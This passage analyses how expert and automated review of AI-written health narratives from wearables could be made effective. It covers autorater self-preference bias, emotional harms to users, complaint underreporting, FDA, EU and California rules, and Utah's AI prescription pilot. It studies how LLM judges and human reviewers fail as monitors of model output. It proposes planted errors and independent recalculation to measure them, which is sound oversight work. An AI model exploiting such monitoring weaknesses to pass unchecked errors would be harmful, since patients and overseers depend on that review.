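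Autoraters also tend to be lenient towards models like themselves. Four of the five models that Philipp and colleagues could check rated their own answers more favourably than models from other families did. Li and colleagues warn that a judge from the same family as the writer may share its blind spots. That risk applies to the Fitbit evaluation, where a Gemini model judged a system built on Gemini. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend a judge from a different family where possible.

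It would help if autoraters could identify the cases that need human review. Winslow and colleagues plan to use an autorater's confidence to decide which cases people should label. But in the German study, seven of the nine models declined to judge in at most 0.51% of cases, while physicians declined more often as the questions became harder. Other methods might produce better confidence estimates, but a service shouldn't rely on the model to flag its own uncertainty.

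Disagreement between separate calculations may be a better signal. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, audited a benchmark of medical score calculations whose reference answers came partly from GPT-4. They gave five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro each patient's notes and the question but not the existing answer. If at least four copies agreed, or three did and another came very close, the team accepted the new answer. Physicians then worked out 50 of the most disputed cases, in most cases without seeing either answer. The new answers matched the physicians' in 74% of these cases and the original ones in 20%. The team estimated that at least 27% of the original answers in the test set were wrong or impossible to calculate, so developers who validated an autorater against them would have drawn wrong conclusions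 about it.

A narrative service could copy this design cheaply. A second program would calculate the week's averages from the readings without seeing the narrative, get 62.7 where the narrative had 53.7, and flag the difference. It could also list the largest changes from the user's baseline and flag any narrative that omitted them. Reviewers would then have a specific discrepancy to resolve, which should take less than three minutes.

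Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the five copies of Gemini were not really independent. If the model misapplied a scoring rule, all five could make the same mistake, and a vote among them would not catch it. Ordinary code would avoid that problem for averages and missing days, but it can't determine whether stress is a reasonable explanation for a faster pulse. Experts would still need to review such explanations and agree on what the data can support.

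## What emotional content does to review and complaints

Even if experts agreed on what conclusions a week of heart-rate data can support, they would also have to consider how a sentence affects its reader. "Your heart-rate pattern may reflect stress" could calm one user and worry another, and the experts would see neither reaction in the readings or the text.

### How heart patients felt about their data

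The eight heart patients in the study by Dai and colleagues found steady readings reassuring but dull. A 73-year-old woman called her blood oxygen screen "relatively boring" because the figure was always between 95 and 99. Participants didn't always mind unusual readings, which made them pay more attention to their health, but constant warnings wore them down. A 67-year-old man said the warnings "shouldn't be there all the time" because they kept reminding him. A 64-year-old man disliked parts of his app that told him something was wrong without explaining what. Some participants had switched off automated summaries that became repetitive.

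The 73-year-old had feared dying of another heart attack, and tracking made her optimistic about the future. She was also the participant who felt breathless but decided not to seek help after a normal oxygen reading. The study reports no harm from her decision, but some heart problems cause breathlessness while blood oxygen stays normal, so an accurate reading can lead to a false conclusion. Her trust in the device helped her live with her disease, but it may also have made a symptom easier to dismiss.

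Dai and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should recognise worry and respond with a simple, reassuring interpretation. This could work against their proposal to offer worried users a clinician's review, because a user the chatbot has just calmed has less reason to accept the offer.

### Anxiety and health care use in larger groups

Larger studies suggest how common such reactions are, especially among people with atrial fibrillation. *Wearable Devices, Health Care Use, and Psychological Well-Being* (2024) covers 172 patients with the condition, 83 of whom used a wearable. Users were more preoccupied with their symptoms and more concerned about their treatment than non-users. One in five users felt anxious and always contacted a doctor after an irregular-rhythm notification. Over nine months, users also had more heart tests and procedures, and phoned or messaged their clinics more.

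*Association of Wearable Device Use With Pulse Rate and Health Care Use* (Wang, Nielsen and colleagues, 2021) matched 125 wearable users with 500 similar patients and followed them for 90 days. Of the wearable users, 17.6% had an ablation, compared with 7.4% of the others. Ablation destroys small areas of heart tissue to stop an abnormal rhythm. The two groups had nearly the same average pulse (75.0 and 75.8 beats per minute) and about the same number of phone calls.

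These studies do not establish that wearables cause unnecessary procedures. Wang and colleagues identified users by searching clinical notes for mentions of a device, so they probably selected patients who were already discussing their symptoms with a doctor. Ablation may also have relieved symptoms that an average pulse doesn't reflect. In both studies, patients who were already worried may have been more likely to buy a wearable.

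Notifications themselves frighten some people. *Evaluation of atrial fibrillation using wearable device signals* describes a study in which researchers gave 6,765 adults an Apple Watch and asked them to report irregular heart rate notifications. Of 76 participants assessed after a notification, 32 (42%) said it had made them anxious. Fifty-nine people then sent in at least one electrocardiogram (ECG) from the watch, and 52 of them had a normal rhythm. Some of those notifications may still have been correct, because atrial fibrillation can come and go. Doctors eventually diagnosed it in at least five participants.

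Evidence from stroke patients is more reassuring. In *Technology engagement is associated with higher perceived physical well-being in stroke patients*, people who had never owned a smartwatch became no more anxious than previous owners when doctors prescribed one. But everyone received a watch, so the comparison can't show whether the watch affected anxiety in both groups.

Sleep trackers have a mixed record too. Dion, Porteous and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, surveyed 1,200 Canadians in 2021, of whom 231 had used a wearable to monitor their sleep. Nearly 45% of these users thought it had helped their sleep, and a similar share thought it had helped their stress. Only 4.5% reported a negative effect, but the question offered three positive answers and one negative, which may have skewed the results in the devices' favor. Users slept about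 an hour less than non-users, and the link between anxiety and short sleep was stronger among users. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether tracking made anxious people sleep worse or poor sleepers bought trackers.

In *Sleep in the age of technology*, Berge, Lundekvam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,002 Norwegian adults about sleep-tracking apps. According to Psychiatric News' *Sleep Tracking Apps May Increase Stress for Adults With Insomnia*, feedback was generally positive, but people with insomnia said the apps could increase their anxiety about sleep. An average over all users can therefore hide harm to the people who most want help. Only about 20% of those invited took part, so the survey may over-represent people with strong views about their sleep.

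### Evidence that supportive narratives help

A service could avoid some of these effects by sending only numbers, but users would lose something. MIT Media Lab's *PhysioLLM* describes an experiment in which 24 Fitbit users talked to one of three chatbots about their sleep. The first had the user's data and statistical findings from it, the second had only the data, and the third was a generic chatbot with neither. People who used the first chatbot understood their health better afterwards. Those who used the generic chatbot became less motivated to change and set goals that were harder to act on.

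The experiment divided only 24 people among three versions, so the groups were small, and it measured understanding and motivation rather than health. Two sleep experts found the system's insights reasonable but thought it gave too much weight to correlations, and they wanted more modest wording when data were sparse. A narrative can evidently help a user while overstating what the data show, so user satisfaction is a poor test of accuracy.

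The most direct clinical evidence comes from therapy chatbots, which do a different job from AI-written health narratives. In November 2025, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a randomised trial of one, Therabot, to an FDA advisory committee. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) records strong improvements in symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders. Humans read every message in near real time and intervened when necessary, so the trial supports Therabot with full human review but doesn't show how well it would work without that review. At the same meeting, Brooke Trainum, a policy director at the APA, a professional association, said there was no high-quality evidence that generative AI can deliver mental health treatment. The trial is a reason to doubt that broad a claim, but it is weak support for an unsupervised app that comments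 on sleep and heart rate.

### Four kinds of emotional harm

Supportive wording can be useful, so reviewers can't delete every sentence that has an emotional effect. They have to recognise when the effect is harmful, and how they can do that depends on the type of harm.

| Harm | Can one text reveal it? | Who could recognise it? | Is there a reference standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False reassurance | Partly, if the reviewer also has the readings | A clinician who knows the condition | A later diagnosis, if someone follows up |
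| Needless alarm | Partly, if the reviewer also has the readings | A clinician, while the user feels the worry | Tests for some diseases, but none for how much worry is reasonable |
| A discouraging account of oneself | Sometimes, but it often builds up | The user, or a mental health professional who talks to them | None for the text, though questionnaires can measure mood |
| Growing reliance | No | The user, their family, or a reviewer with records of use | No agreed threshold |

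False reassurance is easy to miss because it feels like good service. In *Patient experiences with a smartwatch 1L-ECG versus traditional Holter monitoring*, patients said that a normal result from the watch's algorithm made them feel safe and an abnormal one could make them anxious. They didn't consider remote monitoring essential, but thought it could reassure them after an abnormal result. Patients like these would ask for an expert after an alarming result, but would have little reason to after a falsely normal one.

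Needless alarm is more visible, but distress alone doesn't show that a text was wrong. In *Patient Experiences of Digital Technology Use in Interstitial Lung Disease*, some patients worried more when their data confirmed that they were getting worse. A reviewer who removed every upsetting sentence would also remove accurate bad news. Before calling an alarm needless, a clinician needs to know that there was no danger and that the readings gave no good reason to suspect any.

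A health narrative can be accurate in every detail and still discourage the patient. "You missed your activity goal again" may motivate one person but convince another that they are failing to recover from a heart attack. A cardiologist can judge whether the goal was sensible for that patient, but only the patient can report how the message felt.

Reliance is hard to tell apart from sensible self-care. Patients in *Integrating wearable mobile health technologies into chronic heart failure management* checked their watches more often when they felt unwell, and some didn't want to become too dependent on them. In *Experiences of Patients With Atrial Fibrillation Using Technology to Personalize Self-Care Decision-Making*, people used trackers to "self-diagnose" episodes and decide whether to cut down on alcohol or caffeine. Using trackers this way could prevent harm or replace a call to a doctor.

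In *Determinants of Continuous Smartwatch Use and Data-Sharing Preferences*, a survey of 273 smartwatch users, habit predicted continued use about as strongly as satisfaction did. A company that sees a user open the app every morning can't tell whether habit or satisfaction is the reason, or whether the user has stopped trusting their own sense of how they feel.

Research on orthosomnia, a preoccupation with achieving perfect sleep scores, shows the effect of having no standard. *Prevalence of Orthosomnia in a General Population Sample* defined cases by sleep tracker ownership and questionnaire scores for insomnia, general anxiety and worry about sleep. Among 523 people, the share with orthosomnia was 3.0%, 8.6% or 14.0%, depending only on the cut-off for worry about sleep. Reviewers could therefore defend flagging either 3% or 14% of users.

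### Reviewing a series of messages

Suppose a man recovering from a heart attack uses an app to track his progress toward a goal of 8,000 steps a day. On Monday, the app reports that he reached 64% of his goal. The next Monday, it reports that he has missed the goal eight days in a row, and he asks whether his heart is getting weaker. A week later, it reports a 40% drop in his activity. By then he opens the app a dozen times a day and has stopped going for walks.

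All three messages are accurate. A reviewer who saw only one of them would probably approve it, and a reviewer who saw all three, but not the man's question or behaviour, might find them a little blunt. Someone who saw the whole sequence would have reason to ask whether the messages were discouraging him. But he may have stopped walking because he had a cold, so even the full record can only suggest a possible cause, and someone may have to ask him.

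To assess discouragement and reliance, the reviewer therefore needs to see a series of messages and how the user responded. Two messages a day for two weeks make 28 texts, which would take 84 minutes to review at the three minutes per text assumed for the invented service. The 50 hours a day that were enough for 1,000 single reviews would cover about 36 users. Related messages are quicker to read together, but the reviewer would also have to go through the user's questions and activity.

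Reviewers who read a series of narratives can also catch false reassurance that looks minor on any one day. If the app attributes the 70-year-old's raised heart rate to stress on Sunday, poor sleep on Tuesday and a busy week on Friday, each explanation is plausible, but together they give the user three reasons not to call a doctor about one unexplained change.

### From a misleading text to a complaint

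Complaints could in principle supply the user's side of the story without anyone reading millions of messages. The number of complaints depends on how many users get through each step of reporting a problem:

expected reports = misleading texts × share noticed × share attributed to the product × share reported

Suppose that users notice 20% of the 100 seriously misleading narratives a day assumed earlier, attribute 30% of the problems they notice to the narrative, and report 5% of those. Each day they would notice 20, attribute six to the narrative and report 0.3. The company would then receive about 110 reports a year for 36,500 misleading narratives. These shares are assumptions, because nobody has measured them for health narratives.

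The 70-year-old could drop out at any step. If the rhythm problem causes no symptoms, the user has nothing to notice, and after a late diagnosis they may blame the watch or themselves. Someone who does remember the sentence about stress may be more concerned with dealing with their heart condition than with writing to an app company.

Dissatisfied users may also leave without complaining. Chopra, Juarez and colleagues (2025), in *Engagements with Generative AI and Personal Health Informatics*, watched 19 people ask chatbots about their health data. Participants reworded questions when the answers didn't suit them and gave up when they couldn't get the support they wanted, in which case a company would see only that the conversation had ended.

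Users also notice alarming errors more often than comforting ones, a difference the 20% average doesn't show. Someone who rushes to a clinic and learns that nothing is wrong discovers the mistake within hours, while someone the app wrongly calms may never discover it. For example, the average would be 20% if half of the misleading texts were comforting and users noticed 4% of those and 36% of the alarming ones.

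| Type of error | Misleading texts a day | Noticed | Attributed | Reported | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting | 50 | 4% | 30% | 5% | 0.03 |
| Alarming | 50 | 36% | 30% | 5% | 0.27 |
| Total | 100 | 20% | 30% | 5% | 0.30 |

Nine out of ten reports would then concern needless alarm, although comforting errors are just as common. A company that took its complaints seriously would make its narratives calmer. If it did this so badly that all 50 alarming errors became comforting ones, reports would fall by 80%, from 0.3 to 0.06 a day. There would be as many misleading texts as before, and probably more people would delay care. The company could easily mistake the fall in reports for an improvement in safety.

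An easier way to complain would solve only part of this. If a button under each narrative raised the share reported from 5% to 50%, the company would get three reports a day instead of 0.3, but still only one in ten would be about false comfort. The button would also bring more complaints about accurate narratives. If one in 100,000 of the day's million narratives drew a complaint because the user disliked unwelcome but true news, the company would get ten more complaints a day, and someone would have to find the three that mattered among 13.

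### The FDA committee's discussion of mental health devices

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee had to consider emotional harm more directly when it met on November 6, 2025, to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices by then, but none that used generative AI for a mental health condition, so it gave the committee a hypothetical case in which a doctor prescribes an LLM therapy program to an adult with major depression who has refused therapy but is willing to try software at home.

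Members thought such a program could widen access and shorten waiting times, but worried that it might miss signs of self-harm, give unsafe advice, become less accurate after updates or encourage overuse and dependence. They were more cautious about selling it without a prescription, and even more cautious about letting it diagnose depression by itself. For people who already had a diagnosis, they would consider non-prescription use only in mild cases.

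Much of their advice on monitoring suits a series of texts better than a single one. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that monitoring data should track trends over time and could include engagement, adherence and symptoms. The committee also wanted clear ways for patients and clinicians to report adverse events, and labels that warn against excessive use. But Trainum noted that people often ignore frequent alerts. Committee member Tom Maddox argued that reminders alone can't overcome automation bias, and thought regulators might have to restrict what such systems may do.

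The chair, Ami Bhatt, said that the meeting concerned medical devices and not general AI tools, so most health narratives fell outside its scope. Several speakers disputed that boundary. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research organisation, argued that vulnerable users can move quickly from mild problems to a crisis, whatever the product's category. Thomas Hull, whose company Slingshot AI makes a wellness chatbot, replied in effect that well-designed products can stay low-risk under existing policy and don't need overly prescriptive new rules. Both could be right about different users of the same app. A calm sentence about stress is low-risk for most people but dangerous for a few, and the company may not know which users those are.

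In August 2026, the FDA followed with a discussion paper on generative AI devices in general. Many companies had expected draft guidance instead, according to Covington. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in the paper, including some on monitoring after sale. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA received more than 500 comments with competing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. When the FDA asked similar questions about AI devices in 2019, key guidance took years to follow. The committee's ideas about overuse and reporting are still only advice.

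### Privacy and the choice of experts

To detect discouragement or reliance, a reviewer has to read the user's private messages. Dai and colleagues want oversight of conversations with LLM tools to respect patients' privacy boundaries. They point out that even a printable summary for a doctor might include data the patient would rather keep private. A reviewer employed by an app company is a stranger, and besides pulse readings, a month of messages may reveal a person's drinking, details of their marriage and their fear of dying.

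Privacy and protection conflict most when users can choose whether their narratives are reviewed. If review requires consent, people who feel ashamed or are in trouble may be the least likely to agree, and the sample will miss them. If it doesn't require consent, some users will probably write less openly, which makes the narratives worse and the record less informative. Removing names reduces users' exposure, but it also prevents reviewers from identifying and helping a user in danger.

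Test cases avoid some of this. Two MIT speakers told the FDA committee about testing chatbots with simulated people in a crisis, which requires no real patient data. These tests can expose a dangerous reply, but they can't show whether a real 70-year-old felt reassured and put off calling a doctor.

Chase Chick, who runs a company whose licensed counsellors step in when conversations suggest abuse or a risk of harm, told the committee that the human in the loop should always be a licensed clinician. Such clinicians are subject to mandatory-reporting rules, so a user who mentions abuse to an app could trigger a report to the authorities. That may protect someone, but users should know about this before they write.

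Committee member Omer Liran asked how to stop companies from meeting a human-in-the-loop requirement in name only, with too few staff for effective review. Chick proposed requiring enough licensed professionals for the number of users, and holding licence holders accountable if they can't cope. A licence doesn't guarantee competence, though. Patricia Areán, a former division director at the US National Institute of Mental Health, suggested borrowing from how clinicians earn their credentials, with standards for the development team, transcript checks and continuing surveillance. For products aimed at children, the committee wanted specialists in children's mental health.

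A single paragraph of a health narrative can involve several of these specialties. A cardiologist can judge whether three days of raised heart rate need attention, but may have no special skill in recognising that a patient has become afraid to exercise. A psychologist may recognise the fear but miss a heart rhythm problem. Having both review the narrative would cost more, and they could still disagree about whether to comfort the patient or urge caution.

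Experts in the same field can disagree too. One of Dai's participants, a 66-year-old runner, learned in cardiac rehabilitation that her pulse should not exceed a certain level, but it did every time she exercised. A cardiologist told her not to worry if she felt well, since she had been running for years. The rehabilitation staff would have considered a narrative that warned her about her pulse sound advice, while the cardiologist would have found it needlessly alarming.

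## What would make expert review effective

The 66-year-old runner's cardiologist and rehabilitation staff gave her different advice, but a narrative service has to send her a single text, so someone has to decide which standard its reviewers apply. Device law gives jobs like this to a named person, and a narrative service could copy this and several other parts of surveillance almost unchanged.

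### Parts of surveillance that transfer readily

Under Article 15 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, a manufacturer must have at least one qualified person responsible for ensuring that it meets its surveillance duties. The manufacturer may not penalise that person for doing the job properly. A narrative service could appoint a clinician on the same terms. The clinician would decide whether three days of raised resting heart rate call for an appointment, write the rule down and answer for the results. The protection matters because many of these decisions will cost the company money.

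The responsible clinician needs a log that links each narrative to the readings behind it, the metrics and period the system chose, the code it ran, the model version and any later edits. Much of this information already exists inside such products. The Fitbit system that Winslow and colleagues describe determined each question's metrics, time frame and type in separate steps, but its logs of questions and answers were de-identified. An engineer with a de-identified log could find every narrative that counted a missing day as zero but could not warn the people who received them. A separate key that reconnects entries to users would make those warnings possible but would weaken privacy somewhat.

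The service needs to know how many narratives each model version produced and how many of those attributed a raised heart rate to stress. A count of all narratives is easy to keep but not very useful by itself.

The power to suspend a feature works better for narrative services than for devices. A device maker may have to reach thousands of hospitals, while a narrative service can switch off explanations in minutes and keep showing the readings. Amoei and colleagues want named people to be able to pause a tool. Pausing it doesn't help people who have already read a misleading text, so the service also has to send them a correction.

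### Parts that need changing

Device rules sort events into deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Few errors in health narratives fit these categories, because the text harms people only through what they do after reading it. Reviewers should therefore grade an error by what a user might do if they believed it, as Google's clinical raters did.

The 30-day reporting limit is also too long when someone may act on a text the same evening. The table gives invented grades and deadlines. The deadline for the first expert look is counted from when software or a user flags the text.

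| Grade | Example | First expert look | Correction to the user | Decision on suspending that type of statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | Blames stress for a raised pulse with breathlessness | 1 hour | At once, by phone if necessary | Same day |
| Serious | Blames stress for three days of raised pulse without symptoms | 4 hours | Same day | 2 working days |
| Minor | Gives average sleep as 5.4 hours instead of 6.3 | 1 week | In the next narrative | When a trend threshold is crossed |

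CataractBot's users waited an average of 160 minutes for doctors to check answers between other tasks. Meeting a one-hour limit would therefore require reviewers on duty, including on Sunday evenings.

Cause analysis needs changing because an LLM can write different sentences from the same readings. An engineer who reruns the 70-year-old's week once may get a good narrative and close the case. It would be better to run the week 100 times on the version that made the error. If the stress explanation appears in 12 runs before a fix and in one afterwards, the fix has probably helped. This works only if the company can still run the old version. A company that rents its model from another firm would need a contract that guarantees access to old versions, as well as the evidence about known failures that Amoei and colleagues think buyers should demand.

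European device makers already set trend thresholds in advance, but a narrative service should choose indicators that don't depend on users noticing a problem. One such indicator is the share of narratives about a raised heart rate that suggest contacting a professional. If that share is normally 300 in 1,000 and falls to 200 after an update, the service should investigate, even if complaints have also fallen. The missing alerts in Boston are a good reason to set a lower limit as well as an upper one.

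### Where complaints fail

The app can put a complaint button under every narrative and automatically attach the log entry to each complaint. This would prevent the gaps that make many device reports useless to investigators.

The service can't rely mainly on complaints to find faults, because users who are falsely reassured have no reason to complain. The American system of device surveillance depends most on complaints, and that part of it fails when applied to narratives. The service needs other ways to find what its users and reviewers have missed.

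### Testing reviewers and contacting silent users

US laboratory rules for Pap smears show that a law can require evidence of reviewers' accuracy. Everyone who reads the slides must pass a yearly test on slides with known answers, usually ten slides with a pass mark of 90%. Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases their screeners judged normal, and no screener may read more than 100 slides in 24 hours.

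A rule that requires expert review of narratives could also require planted errors to test whether reviewers catch them. People try harder when they know they are being tested, so the service should put the errors into the ordinary queue. Reviewers should know that planted errors exist but not which texts contain them, and the software must stop those texts from reaching users. An outside clinician should write the errors, because a company that writes its own test can make it easy. The service should also include sound narratives that experts have already checked, to measure how often reviewers make a good text worse.

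The service should report reviewer sensitivity separately for each kind of error. An overall figure of 60% could be the average of 95% for wrong calculations, 70% for unsupported causes, 50% for discouraging series of messages and 25% for omissions. With 150 planted errors of each kind a month, the margin of error on each figure would be at most about eight percentage points.

Reviewers should also record their own judgement before seeing the model's text. Telling them to think independently is probably not enough. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial in which cognitive forcing, which prompts people to stop and question their first answer, did not reduce medical students' diagnostic errors. Software can enforce the order by showing the readings, requiring a one-line note, locking it and then opening the narrative. The locked notes would also show how often reviewers abandon a correct judgement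 after reading the text.

To learn about harm, the service has to contact users who never complained. Suppose 200 users have an unexplained rise in heart rate, the service writes to them a month later, and 120 reply. Six have since learned that they have a rhythm disorder, and four of those six had read that stress was the likely cause and waited to seek care. Those four replies would justify a proper comparison with users who read a different explanation, though they would not prove that the text caused the delay. The 80 who didn't reply may include the people who became most ill, so the service should contact them again.

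### The EU AI Act and California's AB 3030

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes close to describing effective review. It requires high-risk AI systems to allow the people who oversee them to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires anyone to measure how many errors those people catch.

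Article 72 comes closer to requiring proof. Makers must collect data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime and evaluate whether it still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 14. A strict regulator could therefore ask for evidence that oversight works in practice, though the Act doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk obligations to December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Medical devices have the later date. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain Article 14. Article 72 is in a different chapter, but it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules defining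 those systems are also postponed, so it should have little effect before the same dates. Stand-alone systems already on the market by the 2027 deadline are exempt unless their makers substantially modify them.

Most wellness narratives would not be high-risk anyway. An app that infers stress from a pulse could conceivably count as emotion recognition, which is on the Act's high-risk list. But the Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from that category.

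Under California's AB 3030, which took effect on January 1, 2025, clinics, hospitals and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about their health must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed are exempt from both requirements.

AB 3030's exemption from the disclaimer requires no minimum reading time, no access to the patient's data and no record of errors caught. Physicians in the simulation by Biro and colleagues missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and under the exemption a clinic could send drafts like those without a warning. Patients would then have less reason to doubt text that a hurried reviewer had approved. The law covers health care providers, so a consumer app company with no clinical practice would generally fall outside it. If lawmakers wrote a similar rule for apps,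 they could allow a service to drop the disclaimer only while its reviewers meet a published sensitivity target.

### Utah's staged review of AI prescriptions

Utah has gone further in tying the amount of human review to results. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

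The agreement includes much of what device surveillance would require. Doctronic must log every decision, tell users how to complain to the state, and report complaints and any harm it learns of. It sends the state monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

The agreement does not specify how often physicians must agree with Doctronic's AI before review becomes lighter. A second pilot, in which Legion Health's AI renews psychiatric prescriptions, does set such a requirement. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

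An agreement rate is a poor test of expert review because careless reviewers agree more often. If 12 of 250 renewals are unsafe, physicians who reject only those 12 have an agreement rate of 95.2%, while physicians who approve all 250 have a rate of 100%.

| Reviewers | Unsafe renewals caught | Agreement with the AI | Above 98%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 12 | 95.2% | No |
| Catch a third of errors | 4 | 98.4% | Yes |
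| Approve everything | 0 | 100% | Yes |

The AI is equally unsafe in all three rows, but Utah would relax review only where review had worked badly. Amoei and colleagues warn against maximising agreement between the clinician and the model, since both may be wrong. Utah could keep its phases, add planted errors, and count a high agreement rate only if the physicians had shown they could recognise unsafe renewals.

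Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information in the rest. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one physician to 97%. Because only disputed cases got a second review, that review could only raise the approval figure. Second physicians would probably have questioned some of the undisputed renewals too.

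TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Doctronic's own physicians reviewed each prescription renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might never learn of it. Similarly, a reviewer who receives a health narrative without the underlying readings might not notice what the AI left out.

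The early safety record is reassuring, though limited. After about three months, no one had reported a serious incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated none of its disagreements with physicians above "minor-to-moderate" medical risk. A State of Utah presentation lists changes made since the launch, including outside validation of the company's data and the removal of one drug.

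Critics object mainly to what happens when full review ends. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) pointed out that a physician still reviewed every renewal. The American College of Physicians argues that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and opposes AI approval without a physician's review at the time. Public Citizen warns in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that staged designs make human review episodic. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic will sample only 10% of cases in the second phase, which would loosen review earlier than the agreement provides.

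Utah is nevertheless expanding the programme with three new pilots, reported in October, that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Officials have also brought in outside evaluators (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*), who would be well placed to test the reviewing physicians as well as the AI. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene in Doctronic's pilot (Associated Press, 2026, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*).

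In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the FDA asked people how they measure AI devices in real use, how they balance expert review against automated monitoring, and what triggers a closer evaluation. Comments closed on December 1, 2025. The request proposed no policy, and monitoring after sale was still an open question in the agency's August 2026 discussion paper.

### A combined design for one app

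Suppose an app sends one narrative a day to each of its 100,000 subscribers. As in the larger invented service, 1 in 10,000 narratives is seriously misleading, or ten a day. A filter flags 80% of the misleading narratives and 1% of the sound ones, and reviewers recognise 60% of the misleading ones they read. Each review takes four minutes instead of three, because reviewers record their own judgement first.

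On Sunday evening, the 70-year-old asks how the week went. The model drafts a narrative that attributes the raised heart rate to stress. A separate program recalculates the averages, compares the last three readings with the user's baseline and flags the draft. The app immediately shows the readings, with Thursday marked as missing, and standard advice on symptoms that need urgent care, and holds back only the explanation. A clinician on duty looks at the chart and writes "up since Friday, cause unknown" before opening the draft, then replaces the sentence about stress with a suggestion to contact a doctor. If no clinician had reviewed the draft within four hours, the app would have sent a message that clinicians wrote in advance for this situation. The next morning, an engineer searches the log for other users who received the same explanation.

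| Task | Amount | Clinician hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged narratives | 1,008 a day | 67.2 |
| Random sample of unflagged narratives | 100 a day | 6.7 |
| Planted errors | 20 a day | 1.3 |
| Narratives from a new version | 3,000 a month | 6.7 |
| Two-week series of messages | 10 users a day, 45 minutes each | 7.5 |
| Complaints | 60 a day, 5 minutes each | 5.0 |
| Follow-up calls | 20 a day, 15 minutes each | 5.0 |
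| Total | | 99.4 |

The app would need about 20 full-time clinicians, 12 or 13 of them on duty each day. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $3 a month per subscriber. The company would also need the responsible clinician, a deputy, a statistician and engineers who can drop other work to trace a fault.

New versions go to 1% of users for three days, and reviewers read all 3,000 resulting narratives. If an update made 1 in 1,000 narratives seriously misleading, reviewers would read about three of these and have an 83% chance of recognising at least one. A full release would produce about 300 seriously misleading narratives in the same three days.

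The company agrees to the stopping rule before launch:

1. The clinician on duty suspends a type of statement, such as stress explanations, after confirming one urgent error that could recur.
2. One serious error in the random sample starts a cause analysis, and two within 30 days suspend the type of statement involved. At the normal error rate, chance alone would produce one in about 4% of 30-day periods and two in fewer than 0.1%.
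3. If reviewers catch fewer than half of the 600 errors planted over 30 days, the app stops sending explanations for flagged weeks. A team with a true sensitivity of 60% would almost never fail this test, while a team at 45% would fail it about 99% of the time.

The feature returns only after engineers have fixed the cause, reviewers have checked the new version and the responsible clinician has signed the decision. The head of product can't overrule that decision.

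Even so, about five of the ten misleading narratives each day would get through. The filter would miss two and reviewers would miss about three. The company would at least know roughly how many got through and which kinds of error its reviewers were worst at catching.

### Cost, privacy, liability and access

Three dollars a month is a lot for an app that charges ten, and a free app may have no fees to cover it. Most of the expense comes from reading flagged narratives. The random sample, planted errors, new-version checks, series reviews and follow-up calls take only 27 hours of work a day, or about 80 cents a month per subscriber. These tasks need not grow with the number of users, so with ten million subscribers they would cost less than a cent a month per subscriber. A company that can't afford to have every flagged narrative read can probably still afford to measure how often it fails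 its users.

The design is harder to defend on privacy, because reviewers read two weeks of a user's private messages and follow-up calls require the user's identity. The company can limit access, delete old entries, ask for consent before reading a series of messages, and use simulated records for planted errors. But keeping any log carries some risk, since a thief or a court could obtain it.

Company lawyers may object that a file showing that reviewers miss 40% of serious errors would help anyone who sues. Lawmakers could give the results of planted-error tests the same status as device reports, which are not necessarily admissions of fault, without protecting a company that ignored the results. Reviewers also have reason to worry, because a clinician who spent four minutes reviewing a text could be blamed for a faulty product and may need a licence in the user's state.

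Utah's agreement leaves patients' legal remedies intact, but it is unclear who would pay. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, says courts have not worked out liability for medical AI, mostly because no one has asked them to. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Doctronic says it has a malpractice policy for its AI. An insurer pricing such a policy for narratives would have good reason to ask for reviewer sensitivity.

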